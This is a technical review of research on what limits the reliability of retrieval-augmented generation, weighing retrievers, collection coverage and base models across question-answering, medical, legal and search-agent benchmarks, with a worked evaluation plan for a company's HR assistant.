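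These two figures are rough estimates of u and b. They suggest each extra point of r would add about 0.7 points of accuracy on such questions. The true value of u is probably higher, because retrieving one document with the answer doesn't guarantee sufficient context. Some questions need several documents, and the search results showed only part of each document. When Liu and Zhu gave GPT-4o all the evidence directly, it answered 87.5% of the questions correctly.

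They also compared the agents question by question. Adjusting statistically for how much evidence each agent found removed 56% to 60% of the stronger agents' advantage over the weakest one. Like the other results, this suggests that more than half of the advantage came through the search. It doesn't prove that the extra evidence caused the extra right answers, since an agent that understands a question better may both search and read better.

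The argument is therefore stronger as a claim about the retrieval stage than about embedding models and vector stores. Systems fail on these questions mostly because the evidence never reaches the prompt, but in a search agent, the base model is part of the reason it doesn't. Later agents have raised the scores much further, and GPT-5.4 reached 94.9% in Vuong and colleagues' November 2026 test.

The example company's assistant sends each employee's question directly to the retriever, so its base model has no influence on r. BrowseComp-Plus would therefore exaggerate how much the company could gain from a better model. The company's questions are also easier to search for. A single search with the employee's own words has a good chance of finding the rule on half days, whereas a BrowseComp question gives a few indirect clues and usually needs many searches.

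### A collection 98 times as large

A growing collection can make a system less accurate even if nobody changes the retriever or the model. To test this, Chen and colleagues expanded their collection to 9,771,311 documents by adding pages from FineWeb-Edu, a large set of educational web pages. They describe this as roughly ten times the original size, but it is about 98 times.

The table shows the effect on search, using each full question as a single query, and on the accuracy of two models. Search-R1-32B is a Qwen model trained to use a search tool.

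| Percentage | Original collection | Enlarged collection |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence in the top 100, BM25 | 4.7 | 8.0 |
| Evidence in the top 100, Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 47.7 | 37.6 |
| Accuracy, Qwen3-32B with BM25 | 3.49 | 5.42 |
| Accuracy, Qwen3-32B with Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 10.36 | 7.11 |
| Accuracy, Search-R1-32B with BM25 | 3.86 | 4.72 |
| Accuracy, Search-R1-32B with Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 10.36 | 8.33 |

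With embedding search, the new documents could only push old ones down the list. But BM25 improved, probably because the larger collection gave it better estimates of how rare each word is. It still found far less of the evidence than the embedding model did.

The losses are surprisingly small for such a large increase, but the added pages were easy to tell apart from the evidence. The researchers chose the original distractions because they resembled the questions, while the added pages were general web text. If the pump company had 98 times as many service reports, the new ones would closely resemble the old ones and would probably displace many more of them.

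The test also used two of the weakest models in the study, which made fewer than two searches per question. Qwen3-32B's drop with the embedding model was about 27 questions out of 830. An agent that searches 20 times might find some documents that a single search would miss. Vuong and colleagues have since tested agents on a collection of 553 million documents, but they used only 57 questions and different evidence documents, so their results don't isolate the effect of collection size.

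### Changing the retriever and the model separately

Anand and colleagues used a mostly fixed pipeline to avoid the problem of models writing their own searches. They combined four levels of retrieval with different amounts of reasoning and gave the model five passages each time. The table shows how often GPT-OSS-20B's answers exactly matched the reference answers on HotpotQA, whose questions each require facts from more than one Wikipedia article.

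| Retrieval | Low reasoning | Medium reasoning | High reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 25.5 | 28.8 | 30.2 |
| Embedding search | 38.5 | 43.9 | 45.5 |
| Embedding search, then reranker | 44.0 | 49.9 | 51.6 |
| Same, with the question also split into parts | 41.2 | 47.4 | 48.8 |

From a baseline of BM25 and low reasoning, replacing BM25 with embedding search and a reranker added 18.5 points, while raising reasoning to high added 4.7. Either change alone raised the time per question from about a tenth of a second to one second, so the company would gain about four times as many points by using the extra time for retrieval.

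The results also fit the accounting formula, in which improving u is worth more when r is higher. High reasoning added 4.7 points with BM25 and 7.6 with the reranker. On MuSiQue, it added 0.5 and 3.3 points respectively. Extra reasoning helped little when the passages didn't contain the answer.

Anand and colleagues mainly varied how much a model reasoned, which is a much smaller change than switching to a stronger model. They also ran Qwen3-8B and the 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4. The three models' best scores were within about a point of one another on HotpotQA but ranged from 60.1% to 66.8% on TriviaQA. None of these models was close to the best available in 2026.

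More elaborate retrieval wasn't always better. Splitting the question into parts lowered scores on HotpotQA but raised them on FRAMES, whose questions each have several conditions. On one HotpotQA question, about the nationality of the actress who played the character Belle Gold, plain embedding search found the evidence. BM25 and the two more complicated methods either missed it or returned too much irrelevant text.

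This suggests choosing the retriever and the amount of reasoning separately for each question. GPT-OSS-20B would have scored 63.9% on HotpotQA if a combination that worked had been picked for each question in hindsight. That figure is too optimistic, because some of the right answers will be lucky with twelve attempts at each question. A small model trained to choose in advance reached 53.2%, compared with 51.6% for the best fixed combination, and reduced the average time from 4.4 seconds to 3.1. On the other three test sets, it gained 1.5 to 2 points with the same base model.

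Ke and colleagues tested seven retrievers and six base models on software tasks and concluded that the retriever often matters more than the model. How much the retriever mattered depended on the task. On APPS, scores ranged from 25.8 with the worst retriever to 38.0 with BM25, the best. On code summarization, scores for the seven retrievers ranged from 87.6 to 87.9.

The formula explains the difference. The code to summarise was already in the prompt, so the system scored 87.4 without retrieval and 88.3 with the ideal context. Because u and b were less than one point apart, compared with 41 points on APPS, even a perfect retriever could hardly help.

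Overlap between the test and the collection may partly account for the APPS result, but it probably doesn't explain BM25's lead. About 84% of the passages retrieved for APPS came from a set of programming-contest solutions, and the researchers had removed only exact copies of the test's solutions. However, BM25 also did best on 100 newer problems, published after the models' training data ended.

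*Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation as a Cooperative Decision-Making Problem* (2026) describes CoRAG, a system that trains a reranker and a base model together. When the researchers swapped these parts with those of other systems, the base model contributed more to the improvement than the reranker did. This is fairly weak evidence against the argument that retrieval decides reliability, because a reranker can't recover passages that the first search missed. The researchers also found that training the two together made the base model less sensitive to the order of the passages, so a better reranker would help less.

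Dige and colleagues tried to improve each part by training it instead of replacing it. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on Ontario court decisions and the embedding model on questions generated from the same decisions. The scores below are for systems with retrieval, on the same 0-to-1 scale as before.

| Parts fine-tuned | Decisions used in training | Later decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.562 | 0.524 |
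| Base model | 0.582 | 0.580 |
| Embedding model | 0.490 | 0.537 |
| Both | 0.546 | 0.552 |

Fine-tuning the base model helped, at least on the later decisions, while fine-tuning the embedding model mostly made the results worse. The researchers suspect that the embedding model became too specialised to its training examples. This is a reason for caution about that kind of training, but it doesn't show that retrieval was unimportant, since adding retrieval had nearly doubled the scores.

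Using a larger base model also brought little benefit. With retrieval, Llama-3-70B scored 0.523 on the training decisions and 0.556 on the later ones, about the same on average as the 8-billion-parameter version. GPT-4 scored only 0.468 and 0.496, but it may have lost points for correct details that the reference answers lacked. The scoring compared each answer's statements with those of a reference, and GPT-4's answers averaged 298 tokens, against 190 for the smaller Llama model.

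### Wrong answers and missing answers

Most of these studies count right answers, but a reliable system also has to avoid giving wrong ones. The HR assistant could give very different numbers of wrong answers and still be 60% accurate. Out of 100 questions, 60 come with sufficient context, and the model misreads the passages for six of them. Of the 40 that don't, it gets six right from general knowledge or by guessing. Employees receive six wrong answers if it declines to answer the other 34, and 40 if it guesses.

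The retriever is equally good in both cases, so the difference comes from the base model and its instructions. This is a serious problem for the argument if "reliability" means more than accuracy. With a better retriever, the model has to decide whether to guess less often, but it doesn't get better at making that decision.

BrowseComp-Plus provides some evidence on this point. Chen and colleagues also asked the agents how confident they were in each answer, then measured calibration error, the mismatch between an agent's stated confidence and how often it was right.

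| Calibration error, percent | BM25 | Qwen3-Embedding-8B |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 13.5 | 9.1 |
| o3 | 12.6 | 16.8 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 22.0 | 12.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51.6 | 44.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 69.0 | 54.7 |

The better retriever lowered the error for four of these five models, by 4 to 14 points, but the differences between models were much larger. With Qwen3-Embedding-8B, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 were almost equally accurate, at 36.1% and 35.4%. But GPT-4.1's calibration error was more than four times as high, so its stated confidence would have been much less useful to someone deciding which answers to check.

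## Finding the weak stage in medical and legal systems

An overall score doesn't show which part of a system to fix, so researchers in medicine and law have tested the stages separately. They disagree about which stage is weakest.

### Medical questions with too little evidence

*Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) tested a design that many published medical systems use. The study used 100 questions that patients had asked doctors online and 100 in the style of the US medical licensing exam. The knowledge base included PubMed articles, textbooks, clinical guidelines and Wikipedia. An embedding model trained on medical searches picked 16 passages for each question. GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B answered the questions with and without the passages.

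The researchers judged every stage against the same 1,924 "must-have statements", each a single fact that an adequate answer needs. Nine medical students marked which statements each passage supported and which passages the models cited. Nine residents and clinical fellows judged the answers without knowing which ones had used retrieval. Together, the 18 experts made 80,482 judgements.

For 31% of the questions, none of the 16 retrieved passages supported any must-have statement. Across all questions, only 21.8% of the passages supported one, and together they covered 40.7% of the statements. The models did not cite all of this evidence. The passages that GPT-4o cited covered 30.6% of the statements, and those that Llama cited covered 22.1%. More than half of the retrieved passages that the models cited were irrelevant. When a patient asked whether poison ivy is contagious, the retriever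 returned passages about the comic-book character Poison Ivy, and Llama used them in its answer.

Retrieval lowered the share of GPT-4o's answers without a factual error from 68.0% to 62.0%, and Llama's from 39.5% to 38.5%. The exact size of GPT-4o's drop is uncertain because it amounts to 12 answers out of 200, and experts agreed only moderately on what counted as factual.

The researchers also compared how fully the answers covered each must-have statement. When no passage supported a statement, Llama's coverage fell from 46.7% without retrieval to 39.4% with it, so the model left out facts it could have given from memory. When GPT-4o had a supporting passage and cited it, coverage rose only from 63.7% to 66.8%. This suggests that even a perfect search would have helped GPT-4o only slightly on these questions.

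Kim and colleagues then tried to repair the system. The model first answered without retrieval, and the system used that answer as the search query. A small model trained on the experts' labels then removed passages that looked irrelevant. The researchers tested each version on new questions from five medical test sets and from case challenges in the journal *JAMA*. The table shows each version's change in accuracy compared with no retrieval, in percentage points.

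| Model | Test sets, original system | Test sets, repaired | *JAMA* cases, original system | *JAMA* cases, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | +2.1 | +6.6 | −0.3 | +5.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | +0.7 | +2.6 | −0.7 | +3.5 |
| GPT-4o | +0.2 | +0.5 | −2.2 | +2.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | −2.6 | −1.0 | −5.0 | −1.0 |

The repaired system beat the original with all nine models that Kim and colleagues tried. But the two strongest, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5-27B, still did no better than they had without retrieval. Their training had probably already covered most of this public medical knowledge. The researchers note that the result could differ for recent guidelines, a hospital's own protocols and patients' records.

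The repair also left many searches unreliable. In one case, the model first suggested parvovirus, so the search focused on parvovirus and missed the evidence for ehrlichiosis, the correct diagnosis. Experts checked the passages retrieved for Llama-3.1-8B in 27 of the *JAMA* cases. Six cases had no relevant passage in the top eight, compared with five before the repair.

### An assistant for midwives

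*MAM-AI* (Ren, 2026) describes a research prototype for nurse-midwives in Zanzibar that runs offline on an Android device. Its collection has 63,650 passages from 87 guideline documents. A small embedding model picks three passages, and Gemma 4 E4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, writes the answer.

Ren concludes that retrieval is "essentially solved" and that the base model is the weaker part. On 3,185 test queries, a small embedding model ranked third among seven retrievers, with 78% of its retrieved passages useful. On 312 cases written by nurses in Kenya, replacing an older embedding model raised the share of useful passages from 27.0% to 39.6%. But the share of the experts' key facts that appeared in the answers only rose from 12.5% to 12.6%, and the base model included 17.8% when it was given no passages.

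Changing the prompt helped much more. The original prompt led the model to reply "see a doctor" in about a third of the Kenyan cases. A new prompt cut this to 3% and raised the share of key facts to 27.9%, but the model still did better without retrieval, at 32.8%. Larger models reached about 47% with the new prompt and no retrieval.

These results show that the base model matters, but "essentially solved" overstates how well the retriever works. Ren (2026) explains in *mamabench and mamaretrieval* that a language model wrote each of the 3,185 test queries from one of the passages, so the queries tend to share the passages' wording. For the Kenyan nurses' own cases, most of the retrieved passages weren't useful. Rerankers raised the share of useful passages from 48.5% to between 72% and 79% on the model-written queries, but left it at 24% to 28% on the nurses' cases.

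### The coverage audit

A retriever may return nothing useful because the collection contains nothing useful. A coverage audit checks for this. For each Kenyan case, Ren pooled the top 20 results from each of seven retrievers and had a language model grade the passages from 0 to 6. A passage about a different clinical problem got 0. Other passages got up to two points each for clinical content, specific guidance, and how much of the text was relevant to the question.

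The search found at least one passage scoring 3 or more, the lenient threshold for usefulness, in 96.5% of the 312 cases. In 89.4%, it found at least one scoring 5 or more, the strict threshold for complete and specific information. About 11 cases therefore had no passage that met the lenient threshold, and about 33 had none that met the strict one.

Pooling seven retrievers makes this a test of the collection rather than of any one search method. The test could still underestimate coverage, because all seven might rank a good passage below 20th. It could also overestimate coverage, because one good passage may not contain all the facts a case requires.

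Ren gives an example of how much the retrieved passages can matter. When a query described a pregnant patient with "severe nausea", the retriever found a section naming suitable drugs, and the answer included them. When the query called her condition "hyperemesis gravidarum", the medical term for severe vomiting in pregnancy, the retriever returned a definition, a general section and a student exercise, and the answer gave her treatment only as "an antiemetic".

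Ren uses this example to argue that the collection's coverage and quality determine the answer. The student exercise was a fault in the collection, but the section naming the drugs was in the collection both times, so the vague answer was also a ranking failure.

Ren ran an oracle test, giving the model the right passages for 2,989 of the artificial queries, but scored only whether the answers stayed faithful to those passages. No test gave the model the right passages for the Kenyan cases and counted the key facts in its answers, so it isn't clear how much of the problem came from the model's reading and how much from the search.

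### German law exams

Al Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues (2026), in *GPBAM*, ran the missing kind of test in law. Their benchmark has 81 practice cases for the German state exam in public law. For each case, a model reads about 900 words of facts and writes a full legal opinion. The reference solutions average 7,080 words and 52 cited provisions, and these citations also serve as a list of what the retriever should find. Three language models graded each opinion from 0 to 100 against the reference solution, and the median grade was used as the score.

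Seven open-weight models wrote the essays without retrieval and with eight retrieval set-ups. The share of cited provisions that reached the prompt ranged from 3.5% to 23.9%, yet no set-up raised any model's score by more than 4.1 points. DeepSeek-V4-Flash gained the most, from 43.8 to 47.9. Qwen3-Next-80B, Magistral-Small and Mistral-Small-3.2 had no statistically significant gain with any set-up.

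In the oracle test, the prompt included the text of 91.3% of the cited provisions. This raised the seven models' scores by 2 to 6 points, and DeepSeek again scored 47.9. Even then, no model cited more than 41.4% of the provisions in the reference solutions. The models were evidently weak at the parts of writing a legal opinion that go beyond knowing which law applies.

A better model made a much larger difference. Claude Opus 5 scored 76.4 without retrieval, but Al Zubaer and colleagues didn't test it with retrieval, so the results don't show whether the strongest models would gain from the provisions. The prompts with and without retrieval also had slightly different instructions. But giving three models only the names of the provisions changed their scores by less than a point, so the gains in the oracle test came mostly from the text of the law.

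Overall recall gave a misleading picture of the search. Adding Bavarian law to a collection of federal law raised the share of cited provisions that the basic set-up found in its top ten results only from 2.3% to 3.5%. However, the share that the collection contained rose from 54.2% to 91.3%. State law made up 38.7% of the cited provisions, and the federal collection had none of them. Recall for state law alone rose from zero to 4.3%.

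The low percentages also understate how well the search worked. Ten passages can contain only about 19% of 52 provisions, so the best ten-passage set-up found about half of what was possible, at 9.6%. Higher recall did not reliably improve the essays either. Adding the Bavarian law changed five models' scores by between −0.8 and +1.8 points.

### Why the studies disagree

The table shows one model from each study. The measures differ, so the comparison is across each row.

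| Task, model and measure | No retrieval | With retrieval | Right passages supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical questions, GPT-4o: % of answers without factual errors | 68.0 | 62.0 | not tested |
| Kenyan cases, Gemma 4 E4B: % of key facts | 32.8 | 27.9 | not tested |
| German law, DeepSeek-V4-Flash: essay score | 43.8 | 47.9 (best set-up) | 47.9 |

The studies disagree partly because they ran different tests. Kim and colleagues showed that the search often failed, but not how much a perfect search would have helped. Ren changed the retriever and saw no improvement, which suggested that the base model was the weak stage, but even the better retriever mostly returned passages that weren't useful. Only Al Zubaer and colleagues could show that the models did poorly even when given nearly all the right text.

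The tasks also differ, since a medical question may depend on a few facts while a legal opinion requires a long argument. But in all three studies, the models had already learned much of the material from public sources. This makes b high in the accounting formula, so finding the right passage adds little. For the example company's private policies, b is low, so these studies don't show that retrieval would be pointless there.

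### Five tests for the company

The company can find its own weak stage with a sample of real questions and five tests:

1. **Closed-book test.** Ask the questions without passages, to see what the model already knows.
2. **Coverage audit.** Search the whole collection by hand and with several retrievers, and mark the passages that answer each question.
3. **Retrieval recall.** Check how often the marked passages reached the prompt. If a question needs several passages, count it only when the prompt had sufficient context.
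4. **Exact-search check.** Repeat the failed searches without the approximate index.
5. **Oracle test.** Give the model the marked passages directly.

The audit has to come before the recall and oracle tests because they use its labels. Suppose the company tests its assistant on 200 questions chosen at random from those its employees have asked, and 120 of the answers are right. After the audit and the recall check, the results look like this:

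| Where the answer was | Questions | Right | Declined | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the prompt | 126 | 112 | 5 | 9 |
| In the knowledge base but not the prompt | 54 | 5 | 31 | 18 |
| Not in the knowledge base | 20 | 3 | 10 | 7 |
| Total | 200 | 120 | 46 | 34 |

The model gets only 14 questions right in the closed-book test, so retrieval is worth having. In the oracle test, it gets 163 of the 180 answerable questions right. Adding the three it answered without any help from the collection gives 166, so a perfect search would raise accuracy from 60% to 83%. Search is the weak stage, because accuracy would reach only 67% if the model read every prompt perfectly but the search stayed the same.

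The next step is to find out why 54 searches failed. Exact search puts the right passage in the top ten for only two of them, so a better index would hardly help. For another 33, the passage ranks between 11th and 100th, where a reranker could recover it. The other 19 have to be checked one by one. In four, a filter had excluded the right file; in six, the splitter had cut the rule in two; and in nine, the passage used different vocabulary from the question.

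If a reranker recovers 25 of the 33, the company can expect about 20 more right answers, because the model won't answer all 25 correctly and would have got a few right anyway. Accuracy would rise to about 70%. Clearer instructions to abstain would be an easier improvement to make first. In the table, 25 of the 34 wrong answers came from prompts that didn't contain the answer, and clearer instructions might prevent many of these without any change to the search.

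### The margin of error

With 200 questions, chance alone can move the result by several points. The usual 95% margin for an accuracy of 60% is

1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 200) ≈ 0.068

or about 7 points either way, so the assistant's true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 53% to 67%. Reducing the margin to 3 points would take about 1,000 questions.

Comparing two versions on the same questions is more precise than testing each on different ones. Suppose that on 200 questions the reranker corrects 26 wrong answers and spoils 6 right ones, for a net gain of 20 answers, or 10 percentage points. The margin of error on that gain is about 5 points. If the company had tested each version on a different set of 200 questions, the margin would be about 9 points, and the same gain would barely exceed it.

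The company should also set some questions aside. If its engineers adjust the system until it does well on these 200, it will score higher on them than on new ones. Kim and colleagues avoided this by testing their repair on questions they hadn't used to find the faults.

### Sorting errors automatically

Going through every failure by hand is slow, so researchers have tried to automate it. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Leung, Belbahri and colleagues, 2025) lists 16 types of error and assigns each to chunking, retrieval, reranking or generation. In one chunking error, a passage said that "the country" faces the Pacific, where most typhoons form, but the splitter had separated it from the text naming the Philippines. A search about typhoons in the Philippines therefore missed the passage.

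Their program checks whether enough of the relevant passages reached the prompt. If so, it attributes the error to the base model. Otherwise, it checks whether the reranker dropped any, and then whether the passages lacked the question's key concepts. If neither explains the error, it attributes the error to the retriever.

The program and the human annotators assigned the same stage to only 57.8% of the 377 errors that both classified. The program attributed 122 errors to the base model, while the annotators attributed 93 to it. This is a serious bias for a company deciding whether to pay for a better model. A likely cause is that a prompt can contain most of the relevant passages and still lack the one fact that matters.

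The error totals were still useful. In a test with 3,108 questions about finance, law and medicine, the program attributed many errors to badly split passages and missed retrievals. Leung and colleagues then split documents at sentence boundaries and gave the model more passages, and the share of right answers rose from 73.3% to 82.8%. Errors attributed to splitting fell from 239 to 88, and those attributed to retrieval fell from 262 to 130. Those attributed to the base model rose from 272 to 288, just over half of the remaining errors.

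*RAGChecker* (2024) introduced a tool that checks answers claim by claim. *Metadata-Driven Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Financial Question Answering* (2025) explains that a language model splits the reference answer and the system's answer into single claims and checks which ones match. Precision is the share of the system's claims that the reference supports, and recall is the share of the reference's claims that the system included.

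Suppose the reference contains two claims, that staff may take half days and that a half day counts as four hours. The assistant answers that half days are allowed, that they count as three hours, and that a manager must approve them. Its precision is 33%, because one of its three claims is supported, and its recall is 50%, because it included one of the two reference claims. The retrieved passages help locate the fault. If they contain the four-hour rule, the model failed to use it. If they contain only the warehouse's three-hour rule, the error came from the search. If no passage mentions a manager's approval, the model added that claim itself.

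Finding a claim in a passage doesn't prove that the model got it from there. *CUE-R* (Jain and Vedam, 2026) tests whether a model used a passage by removing it, replacing it with one on a related topic that doesn't support the answer, or duplicating it, and then asking the question again. In tests of Qwen-3 8B and GPT-5.2 on questions that need several facts, removing or replacing a supporting passage did substantial harm, but removing two did far more than removing either one. Testing passages one at a time can therefore underestimate how much an answer depends on them together.

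### Unreliable judges and missing labels

Many of these methods use a language model as a judge to grade answers, and a judge can look accurate without being useful. Ren compared several judges with 6,853 labels from physicians, who had marked whether answers met particular criteria. Where the physicians agreed with one another, they had marked most criteria as met, so marking every criterion as met would match their labels 85.2% of the time. The judge Ren chose, gpt-oss-120b, matched them only 81.6% of the time, but it identified 67.9% of the unmet criteria, all of which would be missed by marking everything as met.

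Errors like these also make improvements look smaller than they are. Suppose a judge accepts 84% of right answers and rejects 68% of wrong ones, roughly gpt-oss-120b's rates. When the company's assistant is 60% accurate, the judge will accept about 63% of its answers. If a reranker raises the assistant's accuracy to 70%, the judge will accept about 68%, so a 10-point gain will look like about 5 points.

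In Ren's oracle test, Gemma 4 contradicted its passages or added unsupported claims in 2.6% to 3.6% of answers, counting only those that a specialised detector had flagged and GPT-5 had confirmed. When GPT-5 also graded small samples of unflagged answers, the estimates rose to between 19% and 54%. Ren considers the higher estimates unreliable because GPT-5 counted even sound medical advice as unsupported if it wasn't in the three passages. The lower figures are probably too low, but nobody knows by how much.

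The three judges in the German law study ranked the 32 models almost identically, but they could still share a weakness, and no human examiner has checked their grades. When Claude Opus 5 graded 21 of the essays, it ranked them in mostly the same order but graded the better ones more harshly, apparently because it penalised invented provisions more.

Relevance labels are incomplete because nobody can label every passage for every question. Researchers usually label only the passages that a few retrievers rank highly and count all the others as irrelevant. For the midwives' collection, Ren first labelled the top ten passages from three retrievers. A wider check on 100 queries showed that this had caught only about half of the known relevant passages. If a new retriever had returned the other half, they would have counted as errors.

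Ren then labelled the top 20 passages from six retrievers, which covered nearly all the relevant passages known from the wider check. This coverage is weak evidence about passages that none of the retrievers found. Ren therefore recommends relying mainly on whether at least one relevant passage appears near the top, since missing labels affect this measure less than recall. But the measure suits only questions that a single passage can answer. If a legal opinion needs 52 provisions, the retriever would be counted as successful for ranking just one of them near the top.

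With only 200 questions, the company can have people who know its policies grade every answer and look for passages the retrievers missed. It can use a model judge for larger tests after comparing the judge's grades with those people's grades, separately for right and wrong answers.

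## Models that run their own searches

The example company's assistant searches once, using the employee's own words. Search agents write their own queries and can search again. This makes them a harder test of the two common claims that the model isn't aware of its knowledge base and that reliability depends on the search components.

### How the loop changes the argument

Suppose the company switches to an agent, and an employee asks whether the company helps pay for childcare.

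1. The software sends the model the question and a description of the search tool.
2. The model writes a query, such as "childcare benefit". The software runs the search and adds the results to the prompt.
3. The model reads the results. If they don't answer the question, it writes another query, such as "nursery fees".
4. The loop ends when the model answers or reaches a limit on time or searches.

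With q for the question, C for the collection and M for the model, search number t works like this:

q_t = M(q, o₁, …, o_{t−1})

o_t = R_k(q_t, C)

Here q_t is the query and o_t is the list of passages it returns. After T searches, the answer is M(q, o₁, …, o_T).

A model that runs its own searches can still use only the passages that the retriever returns, but its queries help determine which passages those are. This changes the second premise of the argument that retrieval decides reliability.

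The two-collections argument still applies, but less often. The agent can't tell two collections apart if they return the same results for every query it writes. This is less likely than a match on one query, but it can still easily happen. If the agent runs 20 searches for the manager's question about leaking seals and each returns ten passages, it reads at most 200 of the 240 reports. With exact vector search, deleting the rest would change nothing in its prompt.

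### Keyword search with a better agent

In the original BrowseComp-Plus tests, GPT-5 scored 14 points lower with BM25 keyword search than with the best embedding model. Hsu, Yang and Lin (2026) asked in *Rethinking Agentic Search with PI-SERINI* whether keyword search itself caused the gap. Their agent, Pi-Serini, has three tools. The first runs a BM25 search, stores a ranked list of up to 1,000 documents, and shows the model excerpts from the top five. The second shows more of a stored list, and the third opens a document. After 210 seconds the software blocks the tools and tells the model to answer, and at 300 seconds it ends the run.

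They also changed two settings in BM25. The formula multiplies the rarity of each query word by

f · (k₁ + 1) / (f + k₁ · (1 − b + b · L/L̄))

where f is the number of times the word appears in the document, L is the document's length and L̄ is the average length. The setting k₁ controls how quickly repetition stops adding to the score, and b controls how strongly the formula adjusts for length. With the software's default k₁ of 0.9, ten mentions of a word in a document of average length count 1.7 times as much as one mention. With Pi-Serini's k₁ of 25, they count 7.4 times as much. The default suits short passages, but BrowseComp-Plus documents average more than 5,000 words. A page that long may contain a query word once by chance, so repetition is a better sign that the page is about the subject.

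The table compares Pi-Serini with the original agent, which put every search result straight into the prompt. "Evidence listed" (Hsu and colleagues call it surfaced recall) is the share of evidence documents that appeared anywhere in the ranked lists. "Evidence seen" (previewed recall) is the share from which the model saw an excerpt.

| Model, retriever and agent | Accuracy | Evidence listed | Evidence seen |
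|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, default BM25, original agent | 58.3 | 61.7 | 61.7 |
| GPT-5, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, original agent | 73.0 | 79.0 | 79.0 |
| GPT-5, tuned BM25, Pi-Serini | 74.6 | 90.5 | 62.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, tuned BM25, Pi-Serini | 54.8 | 94.1 | 58.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, tuned BM25, Pi-Serini | 69.8 | 81.2 | 43.3 |
| GPT-5.5, tuned BM25, Pi-Serini | 83.1 | 94.7 | 73.6 |

Hsu and colleagues regraded the original agent's answers with their own judge, so GPT-5's scores are about three points higher here than in the original study.

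GPT-5 gained 16 points with BM25, although it had almost the same share of the evidence as before. Much of the gain probably came from opening documents, since the original agent normally showed the model only the first 512 tokens of each. Pi-Serini also matched the embedding-based agent with less of the evidence. An embedding model might therefore do even better inside Pi-Serini, but the researchers didn't try one.

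The retriever's settings still mattered a great deal. On 100 questions with GPT-5.4, changing only BM25's two parameters, k₁ and b, raised accuracy from 64% to 82% and the share of evidence seen from 50.7% to 70.4%. The researchers chose the settings using questions from the same benchmark, but with only two numbers to adjust, overfitting is unlikely to explain an 18-point gain. A company that tests BM25 only with its default settings may wrongly conclude that it performs poorly.

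Longer result lists helped much less than surfaced recall, the share of evidence listed, suggests. When the researchers raised the number of documents per search from 5 to 1,000, surfaced recall rose from 70.5% to 95.8%, but the share of evidence the models saw peaked at 74.7%, with 50 documents per search. The models asked for more of a stored list less than once per question on average, so most of the 1,000 documents never reached the prompt.

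The models also differed in how they dealt with a wrong guess. In an example from Hsu and colleagues, an agent asked about a cosy ramen shop near Tokyo station with a red lantern outside may first try a famous chain such as Ichiran. In the cases they examined where GPT-5.5 did better, it tended to drop a guess that didn't fit and return to the original clues, while Claude Opus 4.7 often kept searching for more about the wrong one.

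### Searching the files directly

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed the retriever in *Beyond Semantic Similarity*. Their agents search the original files with ordinary commands such as grep, which prints every line that contains a given string. An agent can chain commands to find lines that contain two terms, or print only the text around a match. This method, which the researchers call direct corpus interaction, needs no embedding model or vector store and doesn't rank anything.

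On BrowseComp-Plus, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 69.0% when it searched with the embedding model Qwen3-Embedding-8B and 80.0% when it used file-search commands, and the cost of the whole test fell from $1,440 to $1,016. Some of the gain may have come from a difference in software, since only the file-search agent used Claude Code, Anthropic's program for letting a model run commands on a computer. But that agent had no embedding model or vector store, so its reliability can hardly depend on either.

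The file-search agent correctly answered 176 questions that the embedding-based agent got wrong, and the reverse happened on 76. The embedding search had found all of the documents containing the answer in 59 of those 176 cases, some of them in 83, and none in only 34. The file-search agent's main advantage therefore came from what it did after finding a useful document.

GPT-5.4 nano, a much smaller model, showed the same pattern on 100 questions. It found fewer of the documents containing the answer with file-search commands than with the embedding model (28.0% compared with 56.7%), but its accuracy was higher (73% compared with 45%). With the commands, it could search within a document for a name or date and use what it found in the next search. With only grep and a file-reading command, it still scored 61%, and each question cost less than with the embedding model.

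A model searching for exact strings can find an answer that uses different words from the question, because it can guess the missing vocabulary. An agent asked about a pump that rattles at high speed could search for "cavitation". On four subjects from BRIGHT, the benchmark for such questions, Sonnet 4.6 scored between 46.8 and 77.1 with file-search commands. BM25 scored between 13.6 and 27.2, and the best reranker in the comparison scored between 33.9 and 58.2. That reranker was probably a much weaker model than Sonnet, so the gap isn't due only to the commands.

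Direct file search works less well as the collection grows. Li and colleagues doubled the BrowseComp-Plus collection to 200,000 documents by adding general web pages. On a sample of 100 questions, accuracy fell by 13.6 points, and the average number of tool calls per question rose from 38.5 to 86.9. With 400,000 documents, accuracy was 37.5%, and 20 of the runs hit the limit on tool calls. An embedding index is much less sensitive to size. When Chen and colleagues made the same collection 98 times larger, Qwen3-Embedding-8B's top 100 results lost only about a fifth of the evidence they had contained. The example company has less than a twentieth as much text as the original BrowseComp-Plus collection, so direct file search could work well there.

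### When the evidence is in another language

More searching can't help much if the queries don't retrieve the evidence. Lu and colleagues tested this in June 2026 with the version of BrowseComp-Plus in which most of the evidence is in languages other than English. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the strongest of their four agents, ran 28.5 searches per question with Qwen3-Embedding-8B on the original collection and 34.9 on the translated one. Yet the share of the evidence it found fell from 72.8% to 53.8%, and its accuracy fell from 64.7% to 42.3%. Its stated confidence also became less accurate, with calibration error rising from 11.9% to 19.4%.

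GPT-OSS-20B gained little from the extra searches. At its high reasoning setting, it ran about 29 searches per question on the translated collection and answered 15.2% correctly. At its low setting, it reached the same accuracy on the original collection with two searches per question.

The losses varied widely by language. With Qwen3.6-35B-A3B as the agent, accuracy was 27.5% with German evidence and 4.3% with Japanese evidence. When given the Japanese evidence directly, the same model answered 73.9% correctly, so most of the failures came from the search. Each language had only about 70 questions, but a gap this large is unlikely to be chance.

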